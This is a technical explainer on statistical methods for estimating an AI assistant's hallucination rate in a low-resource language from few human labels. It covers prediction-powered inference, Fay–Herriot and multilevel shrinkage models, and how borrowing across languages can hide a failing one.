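A machine judge can score every answer in L, and prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge checks all 2,000 of L's answers from one month and flags 18% of them. Among the 20 labelled answers, it flags 5, namely 4 of the 6 hallucinated answers and 1 correct one. People therefore found a rate of 30% in the sample where the judge found 25%. Adding this 5-point difference to the judge's overall 18% gives an estimate of 23%. As a formula:

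estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (label − judge's score) over the labelled answers

The estimate is lower than 30% because the sample happened to contain more flagged answers than L's traffic does. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, because the correction removes the judge's average error. The name PPI dates from 2023, but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

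A tuned version uses the judge's scores only as far as they help:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average over the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 0 gives the direct estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the untuned formula above. The best value of λ is the slope from a regression of the labels on the judge's scores. Machine-learning researchers call this version PPI++, and survey statisticians call it generalized regression.

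When a judge answers only yes or no, the tuned estimate is an average of the hallucination rates among flagged and unflagged answers, weighted by each group's share of traffic. In L's sample, 4 of the 5 flagged answers were hallucinated (80%), as were 2 of the 15 unflagged ones (13%). Across all of L's traffic, the judge flags 18% of answers and leaves 82% unflagged, so the estimated rate is 0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 13%, or about 25%. The tuned formula gives the same result, with a slope equal to the difference between the two rates, 0.67.

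| Method | Estimate for L | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 30% | 10.5 points |
| Judge, untuned | 23% | 8.8 points |
| Judge, tuned | 25% | 8.2 points |

How much the judge helps depends on the correlation between its scores and the labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives the variance of the tuned estimate as the variance from labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is this correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 0.64, so 20 labels with the judge give the same precision as about 31 labels alone, and the interval is 20% narrower. Matching the precision of 40 labels would take a correlation of about 0.71.

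The judge must not learn from the labels used to correct it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this mistake double-dipping and show that it produces intervals that are too narrow. In an extreme case, an evaluator might rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with all 20 labels. The correction would then be zero, and the "corrected" estimate would be the judge's own average, including any bias on the other 1,980 answers. Mozer adds that providers often update their models without notice, so the evaluator should make sure that the same version scores the labelled and unlabelled answers.

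### Why the correction is noisy

Running the judge on another million answers in L would give a more precise average of the judge's scores, but the evaluator would still have to estimate the judge's average error from only 20 labeled answers. In the example, 2 of the 15 answers the judge did not flag contained hallucinations. The exact interval for that rate runs from 2% to 40%, and unflagged answers make up 82% of L's traffic.

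A weak judge can make the untuned estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. Song and colleagues show that, when only a small share of answers has labels, the untuned version helps only if the variance of the judge's scores is less than twice their covariance with the labels. If scores and labels have equal variance, their correlation has to be above 0.5. Suppose people and the judge each flag 30% of L's answers, but with a correlation of only 0.3. The variance of the judge's errors is then 40% higher than the variance of the labels, so the untuned estimate with 20 labels is only about as precise as an estimate from 14 labels alone.

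Kawano and colleagues observed this effect when they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of benchmark task, with about 27 labels for each. In place of a judge, they first used an older model's answers to the same questions, whose correctness correlated with phi-4's at 0.31. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points with labels alone, 10.6 with the untuned method and 8.0 with the tuned method. When they instead used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, the correlation was 0.61 and both methods had an error of 7.4 points.

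That last improvement is equivalent to having about 23% more labels, whereas the formula predicts 59% for a correlation of 0.61. A likely reason is that the correlation covers all the questions together. Part of it comes from some task types being harder than others, which doesn't help to estimate accuracy on any one type. An evaluator working on L should likewise measure how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones within L, rather than use its correlation with human labels across all 40 languages.

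Tuning has a cost as well, because the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out this cost exactly. For normally distributed data, the tuned method beats the labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. A safer variant, cross-fitting, estimates the slope on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. It needs a correlation of at least 0.35. Their formulas give the following values for 20 labels:

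| Correlation between judge and label | Best slope known | Slope from the same labels | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.46 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 56 | 45 | 37 |

Hallucination labels are yes or no, so the exact values would differ somewhat. In a yes-or-no example from Mani and colleagues, with 20 labels no method is best across the plausible range of judge accuracy, but with 50 labels the tuned method is.

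A correlation of 0.6 may also be optimistic for a low-resource language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, a 2026 study of multilingual judges, found correlations between 0.22 and 0.46 on SSA-MTE, its only dataset with human ratings outside English. The same prompting strategy produced both extremes, 0.22 with Aya as the judge and 0.46 with Gemma. These are rank correlations for translation quality, so they are only a rough guide to hallucinations. The evaluator can't determine the true correlation from L's own labels either, because an observed correlation of 0.6 in 20 labels is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The gain could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than twice as many effective labels.

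The intervals are less trustworthy than the exact binomial one. They usually rely on the normal approximation, and estimating the slope from the same labels makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. On a dataset of protein structures, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed from the labels alone. Cross-fitting largely fixed this. Emmenegger and colleagues saw the same problem. They found that setting λ to 1 improved coverage and reduced accuracy only slightly when the judge's scores were already good.

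If none of L's 20 labeled answers is hallucinated, the labels don't vary, so a slope estimated within L is zero. The tuned estimate is then 0%, again with an interval of zero width. An exact 5% bound therefore still requires 59 clean labels, even with the judge's scores.

### What languages can safely share

The evaluator can reduce the noise in the slope by estimating it from all 40 languages together, as Kawano and colleagues do across their task types. This borrows from other languages only information about how closely the judge's scores follow the labels. The average correction still comes from L's own labels, so a wrong slope makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Suppose scores and labels in L have equal variance, the right slope for L is 0.3, and the pooled slope is 0.7. L's 20 labels then give about the same precision as 19 labels without the judge, compared with 22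 under the right slope. In Kawano and colleagues' benchmark study, intervals with a pooled slope averaged close to 95% coverage across the task types, though each had few labels.

Pooling the correction itself is much riskier. Suppose L's true rate is 30% and the judge's estimate is 18%, which is 12 points too low, while its estimates for the other languages are only 1 point too low. If L supplies 1% of the labels, the pooled correction is about 1.1 points, and the corrected estimate for L is about 19%. More labels in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 19%. Mozer derives this bias for experiments that compare two groups of people, and recommends a separate correction for each group.

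Emmenegger and colleagues use labels from related tasks to learn a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected human ratings, then correct the converted scores with the target task's own labels. They prove that a straight line would add nothing to ideal tuning, because rescaling the scores leaves their correlation with the labels unchanged. Any gain has to come from a curved relationship, for example if scores of 60 and 80 correspond to almost the same human rating but a score of 90 corresponds to a much higher one. A judge that only answers yes or no can't benefit, since a straight line always fits two points, so an evaluator who wants to use this method in L needs a judge that gives graded scores.

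The researchers tested the method on 72 comparisons of how chatbots answered election questions when users stated different identities. With one model's ratings in place of human labels, the method gave the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. It also narrowed the intervals with real human ratings, but 40 labels per comparison were too few to check how often those intervals contained the true value. All the comparisons used the same kind of question and the same pool of annotators, so the judge's errors were probably more alike than they would be across 40 languages. If the curve is wrong for L, the correction from L's own labels still removes the average error, but the interval may be no narrower than before. Reducing the uncertainty further would require smoothing the estimates across languages, so that the rates found in other languages affect the rate reported for L.

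## Borrowing strength from other languages

Small-area estimation combines L's own 30% with a prediction based on the other languages. The standard method is the Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. For each language, it uses the direct estimate and the variance of that estimate's sampling error rather than the individual labels, along with any characteristics that might predict the hallucination rate, such as the language's share of the training data.

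### The Fay–Herriot model

The model has two parts. The sampling model describes how direct estimates vary around the true rate:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error, with variance d

For L, d is 0.30 × 0.70 / 20, or 0.0105. The linking model describes how the true rates of languages vary around the rates that their characteristics predict:

true rate = predicted rate + language effect, with variance σ²

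L's predicted rate is 10%, and languages differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so σ² is 0.04², or 0.0016. The model treats the sampling errors and the language effects as normally distributed.

The evaluator now has two imprecise figures for L, 30% with a variance of 0.0105 and 10% with a variance of 0.0016. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the direct estimate a weight of

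γ = σ² / (σ² + d) = 0.0016 / 0.0121 = 0.13

The estimate for L is then 0.13 × 30% + 0.87 × 10%, or 12.6%. The remaining error has a variance of γ × d and a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%. The exact interval from L's labels alone ran from 12% to 54%.

Nearly all of the extra precision comes from the other languages. With no labelled answers in L, the model would still estimate 10%, with an interval from 2% to 18%. The 20 labels in L move the estimate up by 2.6 points and narrow the interval by about half a point on each side. The table shows the results for larger numbers of labels, assuming 30% of the labelled answers are errors each time.

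| Labels in L | Weight on L's own labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 2% to 18% |
| 20 | 13% | 12.6% | 5% to 20% |
| 100 | 43% | 18.6% | 13% to 25% |
| 500 | 79% | 25.8% | 22% to 29% |

The estimate approaches L's true rate with enough labels, even if the linking model is wrong. With only 20 labels, it depends mostly on the linking model, and the interval can be badly wrong if L is an unusual language. The first row describes a possible use of the model for languages with no labels, but Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such estimates are reliable.

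### How much languages differ

L's result depends more on the 4-point standard deviation than on the 20 labels. L's 30% must be mostly chance if languages barely differ from their predictions, but it could easily be real if they differ a lot.

| Standard deviation between languages | Weight on L's own labels | Estimate for L | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 10.7% | 7% to 15% |
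| 4 points | 13% | 12.6% | 5% to 20% |
| 11 points | 54% | 20.7% | 6% to 35% |
| 20 points | 79% | 25.8% | 8% to 44% |

The 11-point row is based on the four rates Thoresen and Smart reported for Gemma-3-12B-IT, which range from 3% in English to 27% in Icelandic and have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Characteristics such as training-data share would probably explain part of that spread and so make σ smaller, but four languages are too few to estimate by how much.

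Evaluators usually estimate σ² from the same data as the rates. Fogliato and colleagues take the average squared gap between the direct estimates and the predictions, and subtract the part that sampling error would produce on its own:

σ² = average of (direct estimate − predicted rate)² − average of d, or zero if this is negative

Suppose each of 40 languages has 20 labels and a predicted rate of about 10%. Sampling error then contributes 0.10 × 0.90 / 20, or 0.0045, to the average squared gap. If that average is 0.0061, the remainder is 0.0016, and its square root is the standard deviation of 4 points.

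But an average of 40 squared gaps has a standard error of about 0.0014 here, so this estimate of σ² is barely distinguishable from zero. When the true standard deviation is 4 points, roughly one evaluation in ten will produce an estimate of exactly zero. An estimate of zero gives every language its predicted rate and an interval of zero width, regardless of its own labels. The estimate also depends heavily on L, whose squared gap of 0.20², or 0.04, contributes 0.001 of the 0.0061. Without L, the estimate of σ² would be only about 0.0007.

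*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate σ² and then treat it as known. A *full Bayes* analysis gives σ² a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and averages the results over the values that remain plausible afterwards. Suppose standard deviations of 2, 4 and 6 points all fit the data equally well. Averaging over them gives an estimate of 12.8% for L, almost the same as before, but the interval is about 14% wider because it includes the uncertainty about σ. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a tutorial, repeats the statistician Dennis Lindley's complaint that nobody is less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian. For 40 languages with few labels each, full Bayes is the safer choice, but the prior can affect the answer, so the evaluator should report it.

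### Rare errors

The Fay–Herriot model treats d as known, but evaluators often calculate it from the same few labels as the direct estimate, which causes problems when errors are rare. With 6 errors in 20, d is 0.0105 and L's labels get a weight of 13%. With 1 error in 20, d falls to 0.0024 and the weight rises to 40%, although the number of labels is the same. The model therefore corrects the estimate less when a sample has too few errors by chance than when it has too many. With no errors, d is zero, the weight is 100%, and the estimated hallucination rate is exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

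Kawano and colleagues handled this by excluding any task type whose sampled labels were all the same, which removed fewer than one of their 34 task types per sample on average. From the start, they had also excluded a task type on which the model answered every question correctly. Their results therefore don't cover the case that matters most for a good assistant, where many languages would have no errors among their 20 labels.

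One remedy is to pool the variance across groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) averages the variability of individual results over all groups, then divides it by the number of results in each group. In its tests on hospital data, direct intervals with pooled variances had close to the stated coverage on average, while those with separately estimated variances contained the true value too rarely. If answers in the other languages have an error rate of about 10%, pooling lowers d for L from 0.0105 to 0.0045. The weight on L's labels doubles to 26%, and the estimate rises from 12.6% to 15.2%.

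A more thorough remedy is a multilevel logistic model, also called a logistic mixed model, which works with the individual labels:

number of errors in a language ~ Binomial(number of labels, p)

ln(p / (1 − p)) = predicted value + language effect

The first line replaces the normal approximation with the exact distribution of error counts. The second places the language effects on the log-odds scale, where any value corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%. The same language effects also produce smaller differences between languages when rates are low. For example, a standard deviation that puts most languages between 4% and 21% when the prediction is 10% puts them between about 1% and 5% when the prediction is 2%. The Fay–Herriot model with a 4-point standard deviation would instead give a range from −6% to 10% for the same 2% prediction.

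The table compares the three versions for L. All use a predicted rate of about 10% and a standard deviation of about 4 points.

| Model | 6 errors in 20 | No errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fay–Herriot, variance from L's labels | 12.6% (5% to 20%) | 0% (0% to 0%) |
| Fay–Herriot, pooled variance | 15.2% (8.5% to 22%) | 7.4% (1% to 14%) |
| Logistic | 16% (8% to 26%) | 8% (3% to 14%) |

The logistic model can also include a term for each question. If annotators label the same translated questions in every language, and L's 20 questions also caused more errors than average in the other languages, the model attributes part of L's high error rate to the questions. Further terms can account for strict annotators or for claims that come from the same answer.

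One reason to keep the simpler model is that an evaluator can fit it to published rates without having the labels. It can also use direct estimates that already correct for unequal sampling, whereas a logistic model has to include whatever affected the chance of selection, such as answer length if the evaluator sampled long answers at twice the rate of short ones. Logistic models also have no simple formula for their estimates, so software has to approximate them by simulation, which adds settings and checks that can go wrong.

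### Predicting a language's rate

In practice, the 10% prediction for L comes from a regression of the languages' rates on covariates, meaning characteristics known for every language. Obvious candidates are each language's share of the training data, its family, its script, and its average score from a machine judge.

Training-data share is easy to justify as a covariate but may predict little. Thoresen and Smart's results conflict with those of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues on whether it matters. If it doesn't, adding it would leave σ almost unchanged. Developers also rarely publish the shares, so outside evaluators would need a proxy, such as the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl.

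A judge's average score is more promising because it measures the assistant's answers directly, and the judge can score thousands of them. The regression can correct a bias that is the same in every language. If the judge reports half the true error rate in each one, the regression will double its figures. But if the judge misses an unusually large share of errors in L, the regression will predict too low a rate for L.

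In the earlier example, the judge flagged 18% of L's answers. Suppose a regression across the other languages gives

predicted rate = 2% + 0.8 × share of answers flagged

and reduces the standard deviation of the language effects from 4 to 3 points. L's predicted rate is then 16.4% instead of 10%, and its final estimate is 17.5%, with an interval from 12% to 23%. The labels from L are the same ones that gave 12.6% before. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of a 15% limit, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of covariate. An evaluator therefore needs some way of checking linking models against data, such as cross-validation.

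The same judge can also improve the direct estimate, as in the tuned prediction-powered estimate of 25% for L. Kawano and colleagues use the judge for both the prediction and the direct estimate. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, is a Fay–Herriot model with the tuned estimate in place of the plain average of the labels. For L, the better direct estimate makes little difference. Its weight rises from 13% to 19%, the smoothed estimate changes from 12.6% to 12.9%, and the interval is still about 7 points either side. A better prediction helps much more when labels are this scarce. A covariate that cut the standard deviation between languages from 4 points to 2 would nearly halve the width of the interval.

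The model can group languages by family and script. In a nested version, each language's rate is the predicted rate plus an effect shared by its family and an effect of its own. Suppose family effects have a variance of 0.0010 and language effects a variance of 0.0006, which add up to the earlier 0.0016. L has four relatives with 20 labels each, and their rates are on average 5 points above their predictions.

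Some of that 5-point gap is probably due to chance. The average of four languages has a variance of (0.0006 + 0.0045) / 4, or about 0.0013, so the model attributes 0.0010 / (0.0010 + 0.0013), or 44%, of the gap to the family. This raises L's predicted rate from 10% to 12.2%, and combining that prediction with L's own labels gives an estimate of 14%. If the relatives had shown no family effect, the estimate for L would have been slightly lower than 12.6%, because the model would have given more weight to its prediction.

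Related languages can use different scripts, and unrelated languages can share one. Urdu is closely related to Hindi but has a script based on Arabic, so it might share some problems with Hindi and others with Arabic. A model can represent this with separate effects for family and script. With 40 languages, though, many families and scripts would have only one or two members, and the data would not be enough to separate a family effect from the effect of a single language.

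### Tests with known answers

The tests below estimated accuracy, user satisfaction or errors in medical predictions. None measured hallucination in individual low-resource languages. In each test, the researchers treated a large dataset as the truth, repeatedly drew small samples from it, and compared the estimates from those samples with the results from the full dataset.

Fogliato and colleagues tested four small language models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on collections of multiple-choice questions. They divided each collection into subgroups by topic or task. They then sampled questions from each subgroup, sometimes as few as 10, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. Their empirical Bayes estimates had an average squared error about 30% below that of direct estimates, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. Direct estimates would need about 43% more labels to match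 this. Two of the collections, XNLI and XCOPA, are multilingual, but they test reasoning and don't ask a model to write factual answers.

Their test closest to hallucination used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. The typical error fell from about 11.0 percentage points to 9.8. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, it rose from 3.2 points to 4.0. Most BIG-bench subgroups were large, so the direct estimates were already precise, while the regression's predictions alone had a typical error of 14 points.

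Fogliato and colleagues also removed covariates one at a time and found that the language model's identity and confidence scores were the most useful, while descriptions of the topics added little. The regression had mainly learned which models were good overall. If the same happened with languages, the regression would predict reasonably well for a typical language but would not identify the languages where models do badly.

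Herlihy and colleagues tested a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and divided them into 32 groups by combinations of race, age and gender. One sample contained 2,689 women but only 6 Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. The same shortage of data arises for small groups of users.

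Their main method predicts a group's result by adding effects for race, age, gender and average clinical characteristics, plus a separate effect for each group. A penalty on the size of the effects (the "lasso") tends to set them to zero unless the data support them. The estimate for older Hispanic women can therefore borrow from data on other Hispanic patients, other women and other older patients. This method, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage formula all had much smaller errors than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly, which suggests that borrowing matters more than the exact formula. The lasso method's intervals were up to 20% narrower than direct ones, and their average coverage stayed close to the stated level.

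A second dataset, on speech recognition, shows how easily such models can go wrong when labels are related. It had 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the recordings as independent, they found that race and gender together affected error rates in a way their separate effects could not explain. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the evidence for this disappeared. Claims from the same answer are similarly related, so a model that treats them as independent will give L's own data too much weight.

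Kawano and colleagues provide the most recent evidence and the clearest account of where the gains come from. In their phi-4 test, with about 27 labels for each of 34 task types, they added the parts of their method one at a time. The version below uses question difficulty, measured by the share of earlier models that answered correctly.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 points |
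| Pooling across task types, no covariates | 8.0 points |
| Plus correction of each direct estimate for question difficulty | 7.2 points |
| Plus average difficulty of the task type as a covariate | 6.1 points |
| Plus nesting of task types within benchmarks | 5.9 points |

With twice as many labels and no borrowing, the error was 5.6 points, so the full method reduced the error almost as much as doubling the labels did. The largest improvement came from the covariate. Pooling alone barely reduced the error, probably because the model's accuracy varied so widely between task types that the average of the others was a poor guide to any one of them.

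The strong covariate that Kawano and colleagues used would be hard to reproduce in language L. They could use the results of about 2,200 earlier models because computers had graded all of those models' answers. Someone evaluating hallucinations would need trusted labels for many earlier models' answers to the same questions in L, and those are even scarcer than labels for the current assistant's answers.

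Weaker information helped less, and its accuracy on individual questions was a poor guide to how much it helped. Kawano and colleagues also tried the answers of two single models, a mathematics specialist and a small general model, whose correctness had nearly the same correlation with phi-4's (0.31 and 0.33). As a covariate in the basic Fay–Herriot model, the general model's average accuracy reduced the error to 7.2 points, but the specialist's reduced it only to 7.8. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading about which task types were hard for phi-4. An evaluator choosing a judge should therefore check how well the judge's average scores track human-labelled rates across languages, as well as how often it is right about single answers.

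In their second test, on the PRISM ratings, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the average ratings of the 63 groups. Each group combined one language model with one type of conversation, and had about 108 labels. The typical error was 2.5 points on the 100-point scale with labels alone, 2.3 with smoothing based on the judge, and 1.5 when the researchers added information about each response. That information included whether the user had chosen the response over another, which is strongly related to the rating, but an assistant that shows one answer at a time can't record it. The 2.3-point error is probably a better guide to what an evaluator of L could expect, and even that may be optimistic, because a judge that ranks chatbots well in English conversations may not rank languages well if it misses more errors in some of them.

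Adding nested groupings reduced the error from 2.3 to 1.9 points when the judge was the only source of information, but increased it from 1.5 to 1.7 points when the other information was present. Grouping languages by family might likewise reduce error when the covariates are weak and increase it when they are strong.

### Use by official evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the British government, released a software package for models of this kind in 2025. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for multilevel models of evaluation results, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Users can nest answers within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within language models. AISI's summary of the work, also titled *HiBayES*, reports that the method coped with tasks that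 language models had either always or never solved, which present the same difficulty as a language with no observed errors.

That test had only 10 attempts per task, but the paper's two question-answering examples have far more data than an evaluator of L would have. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the paper's model estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84%, respectively. These estimates are close to the plain averages, as expected with so many answers. The example shows how to run the software, but it can't show how good the estimates are with 20 labels.

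The priors in that example also need changing before anyone uses them for languages. Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between subject areas a prior that makes values above about 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely. The gap between coding and reasoning was 1.8, but they had thousands of answers, which outweighed the prior; 20 labels per language might not outweigh it. Near a rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 0.1 on this scale is less than one percentage point, and a model with that value would estimate L's rate at 10.4%. They recommend simulating data from the priors first to see whether the results look realistic, which should reveal the problem.

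Luettgau and colleagues also say that multilevel models need no correction for multiple comparisons, since they estimate all groups together. Shrinkage reduces the risk of singling out a language that was just unlucky, because it moves extreme results the most. For L, the Bonferroni correction gives a very wide interval (6% to 68%), while shrinkage gives a narrow one centred near 10%. But unlike the Bonferroni correction, this protection depends on the linking model being right.

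AISI has since released optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation early once its results are precise enough. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to combine results across tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool also requests more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. The same caution would apply to measuring rare hallucinations.

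Evaluators who adapt this idea to human labelling should choose the interval carefully. Suppose they stop labelling a language once its interval extends no more than 10 points either side of the estimate. L's interval from the Fay–Herriot model meets this rule before anyone has labelled an answer in L, because the other languages alone give an interval of 7.8 points either side. An interval based only on L's own labels would need about 80 of them to meet the rule, if the observed rate stayed at 30%.

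*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions users might ask. A claim about L's traffic is about the wider set, so having the assistant answer the same 20 questions ten times would provide less evidence than labels on 200 different questions. The repeats would show how consistent the assistant is on those 20 questions but would not add new ones.

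For this wider measure, the mixed models gave estimates similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, says that this holds when the models are "well specified", and that they rely on more assumptions than simple averages. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a similar breakdown of variation to compare languages.

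One of NIST's three benchmarks, Global-MMLU Lite, includes low-resource languages. The version described in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* covers 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. But it tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option in Yoruba may still invent facts when it writes its own answer.

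## How borrowing can hide a failing language

Suppose L's true hallucination rate is 30%, exactly the rate in its 20 labels. The Fay–Herriot model still gives an estimate of 12.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.3% to 19.9%. A developer that releases the assistant in every language whose interval ends below 20% would therefore release it in L.

An unlucky sample is not to blame. With d fixed at 0.0105, the top of L's interval is

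upper end = 0.13 × observed rate + 0.87 × 10% + 7.3 points

If all 20 answers were hallucinated, this would come to 29.2%, still below the true rate of 30%. No sample of 20 could therefore produce an interval that contains the true rate, so per-group coverage for L is zero. Recalculating d from each sample hardly helps, because the interval would then contain 30% only if 17 or 18 of the 20 answers were hallucinated, which happens in about one sample in two million. But L would meet the 20% limit whenever 6 or fewer answers were hallucinated, which happens in 61% of samples. With the exact interval from its own labels, L would meet the limit only if all 20 answers were correct, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

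The other versions of the model do somewhat better. With 6 errors in 20, the upper end of the interval was 22% with a pooled variance and 26% with the logistic model. L would not pass under either version, although neither interval reaches 30%.

### Where the bias comes from

L's direct estimate is right on average over repeated samples, but the prediction stays at 10%. So

average estimate = γ × true rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate

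Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

bias = −(1 − γ) × (true rate − predicted rate)

For L, this is 0.87 × 20, so the estimate is 17.4 points too low on average. It also varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of γ × √d, or 1.4 points. Several evaluators who each drew 20 fresh answers and used the same model would therefore get similar estimates that were all much too low.

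The interval extends 7.3 points either side because the model assumes that languages differ from their predictions by about 4 points, which would bias the estimate by about 3.5 points. L differs from its prediction by 20 points, or five standard deviations. If the differences followed a normal distribution, fewer than one language in a million would be that far out. The model therefore attributes L's high error count to chance.

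More labels reduce the bias, but they also narrow the interval. The table keeps the standard deviation between languages at 4 points.

| Labels in L | Average bias | Interval if exactly 30% are errors | Coverage for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −17.4 points | 5% to 20% | 0% |
| 131 | −10.0 points | 14% to 26% | 1% |
| 500 | −4.2 points | 22% to 29% | 36% |
| 2,000 | −1.2 points | 27% to 31% | 77% |

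With 131 labels, L's own data and the prediction get equal weight, and the Fay–Herriot interval still misses the true rate. An exact interval from the same labels would run from about 22% to 38%. If the observed rate stayed at 30%, L would need about 720 labels for the Fay–Herriot interval to include the true rate.

### Re-estimating the spread between languages

A language as unusual as L raises the estimate of σ², but its squared gap is only one of the 40 being averaged. Suppose the other 39 languages differ from their predictions by 4 points, and the evaluator re-estimates σ² with L included. The standard deviation rises to about 5 points. L's interval becomes 5% to 23% with 20 labels, 16% to 28% with 131, and 23% to 31% with 500. L no longer passes the 20% limit, but its interval contains the true rate only with 500 labels.

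Even this improvement may not be available. In the earlier example, where every language had 20 labels, the 4-point estimate already included L. Without L, it would have been about 2.7 points, and L's interval would have been 6% to 16%.

A failing language is harder to miss when others are failing too. If 8 of the 40 languages had a true rate of 30%, the standard deviation would be nearly 10 points, and L's interval would run from 6% to 33% even if its predicted rate stayed at 10%.

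### Why average coverage still looks good

Benchmark tests of these methods report coverage close to 95%, but coverage for L could still be zero. The next table shows how coverage depends on a language's true rate when the language has 20 labels and a predicted rate of 10%. It uses the model's normal approximation, with d fixed at 0.0105.

| True rate | Per-group coverage |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% |
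| 14% | 99.8% |
| 16% | 94% |
| 18% | 61% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 22% | 1% |
| 30% | 0% |

If true rates follow the linking model, most languages are in the first few rows or equally far below 10%. Their extra coverage offsets the few languages with almost no coverage, so the average coverage is 95%.

Hoff plots the same pattern for groups whose sampling variance equals the variance between groups, as L's does with 131 labels. For these groups, coverage is 96% at one standard deviation from the prediction, 78% at two, 41% at three and about 1% at five.

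Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, show that intervals for a group's next observation have this problem too. In their example, with three observations per group and a target of 75%, their formula gives coverage of about 77% for a group at the predicted value, 51% for one about four standard deviations away, and close to zero for groups much further out. Coverage declines more slowly than for L because the interval must also allow for the randomness of a single observation, which makes it wider. They also show that if the data are not normally distributed, coverage can be wrong even on average. Their example is a population with only two possible values, like yes-or-no hallucination labels. Their paper's main subject is a conformal method that avoids both problems.

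Real groups are not always so extreme. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, used radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. They treated the observed county averages as the truth and simulated 10,000 new surveys. The empirical Bayes intervals were about 30% narrower than direct ones, and their coverage averaged about 95%, ranging from about 91% to 98% across counties. The undercoverage was mild partly because these intervals used a multiplier larger than 1.96 for counties with few homes.

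The AI benchmarks don't show whether their worst groups were closer to these counties or to L. Fogliato and colleagues used datasets with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. With 200 subgroups, ten could have zero coverage and the average could still be 95%. In the PRISM test by Kawano and colleagues, average coverage was between 94.3% and 96.4%, but these averages weighted each group by its share of traffic. The smallest group had 423 of the 68,371 responses. If its interval had never contained the true value, the reported coverage would have dropped by only about 0.6 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out.

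### Evidence from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have studied this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a genetic mutation. Each type is a "basket", often with very few patients, so statisticians borrow information between baskets. A drug that doesn't work for one cancer can then appear to work because it helps patients with the others. In the same way, the assistant can appear reliable in L because it is reliable in other languages.

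In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients each. They treated a 15% response rate as inactive and aimed for 45%. One of their methods, a hierarchical model of the same kind as the logistic model for languages, estimated the spread between baskets from the data. They set this method's threshold so that an inactive basket would pass 10% of the time if the drug worked in none of the five.

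The false-positive rate in the inactive baskets rose to 16.9% when the drug worked in one basket, and to between 21.6% and 42.1% when it worked in two to four. Analysing each basket separately avoids this inflation, because one basket's results can't affect another's. The hierarchical model estimated the spread from the data, so the simulation also suggests that re-estimating σ² is not enough protection when groups are few and small.

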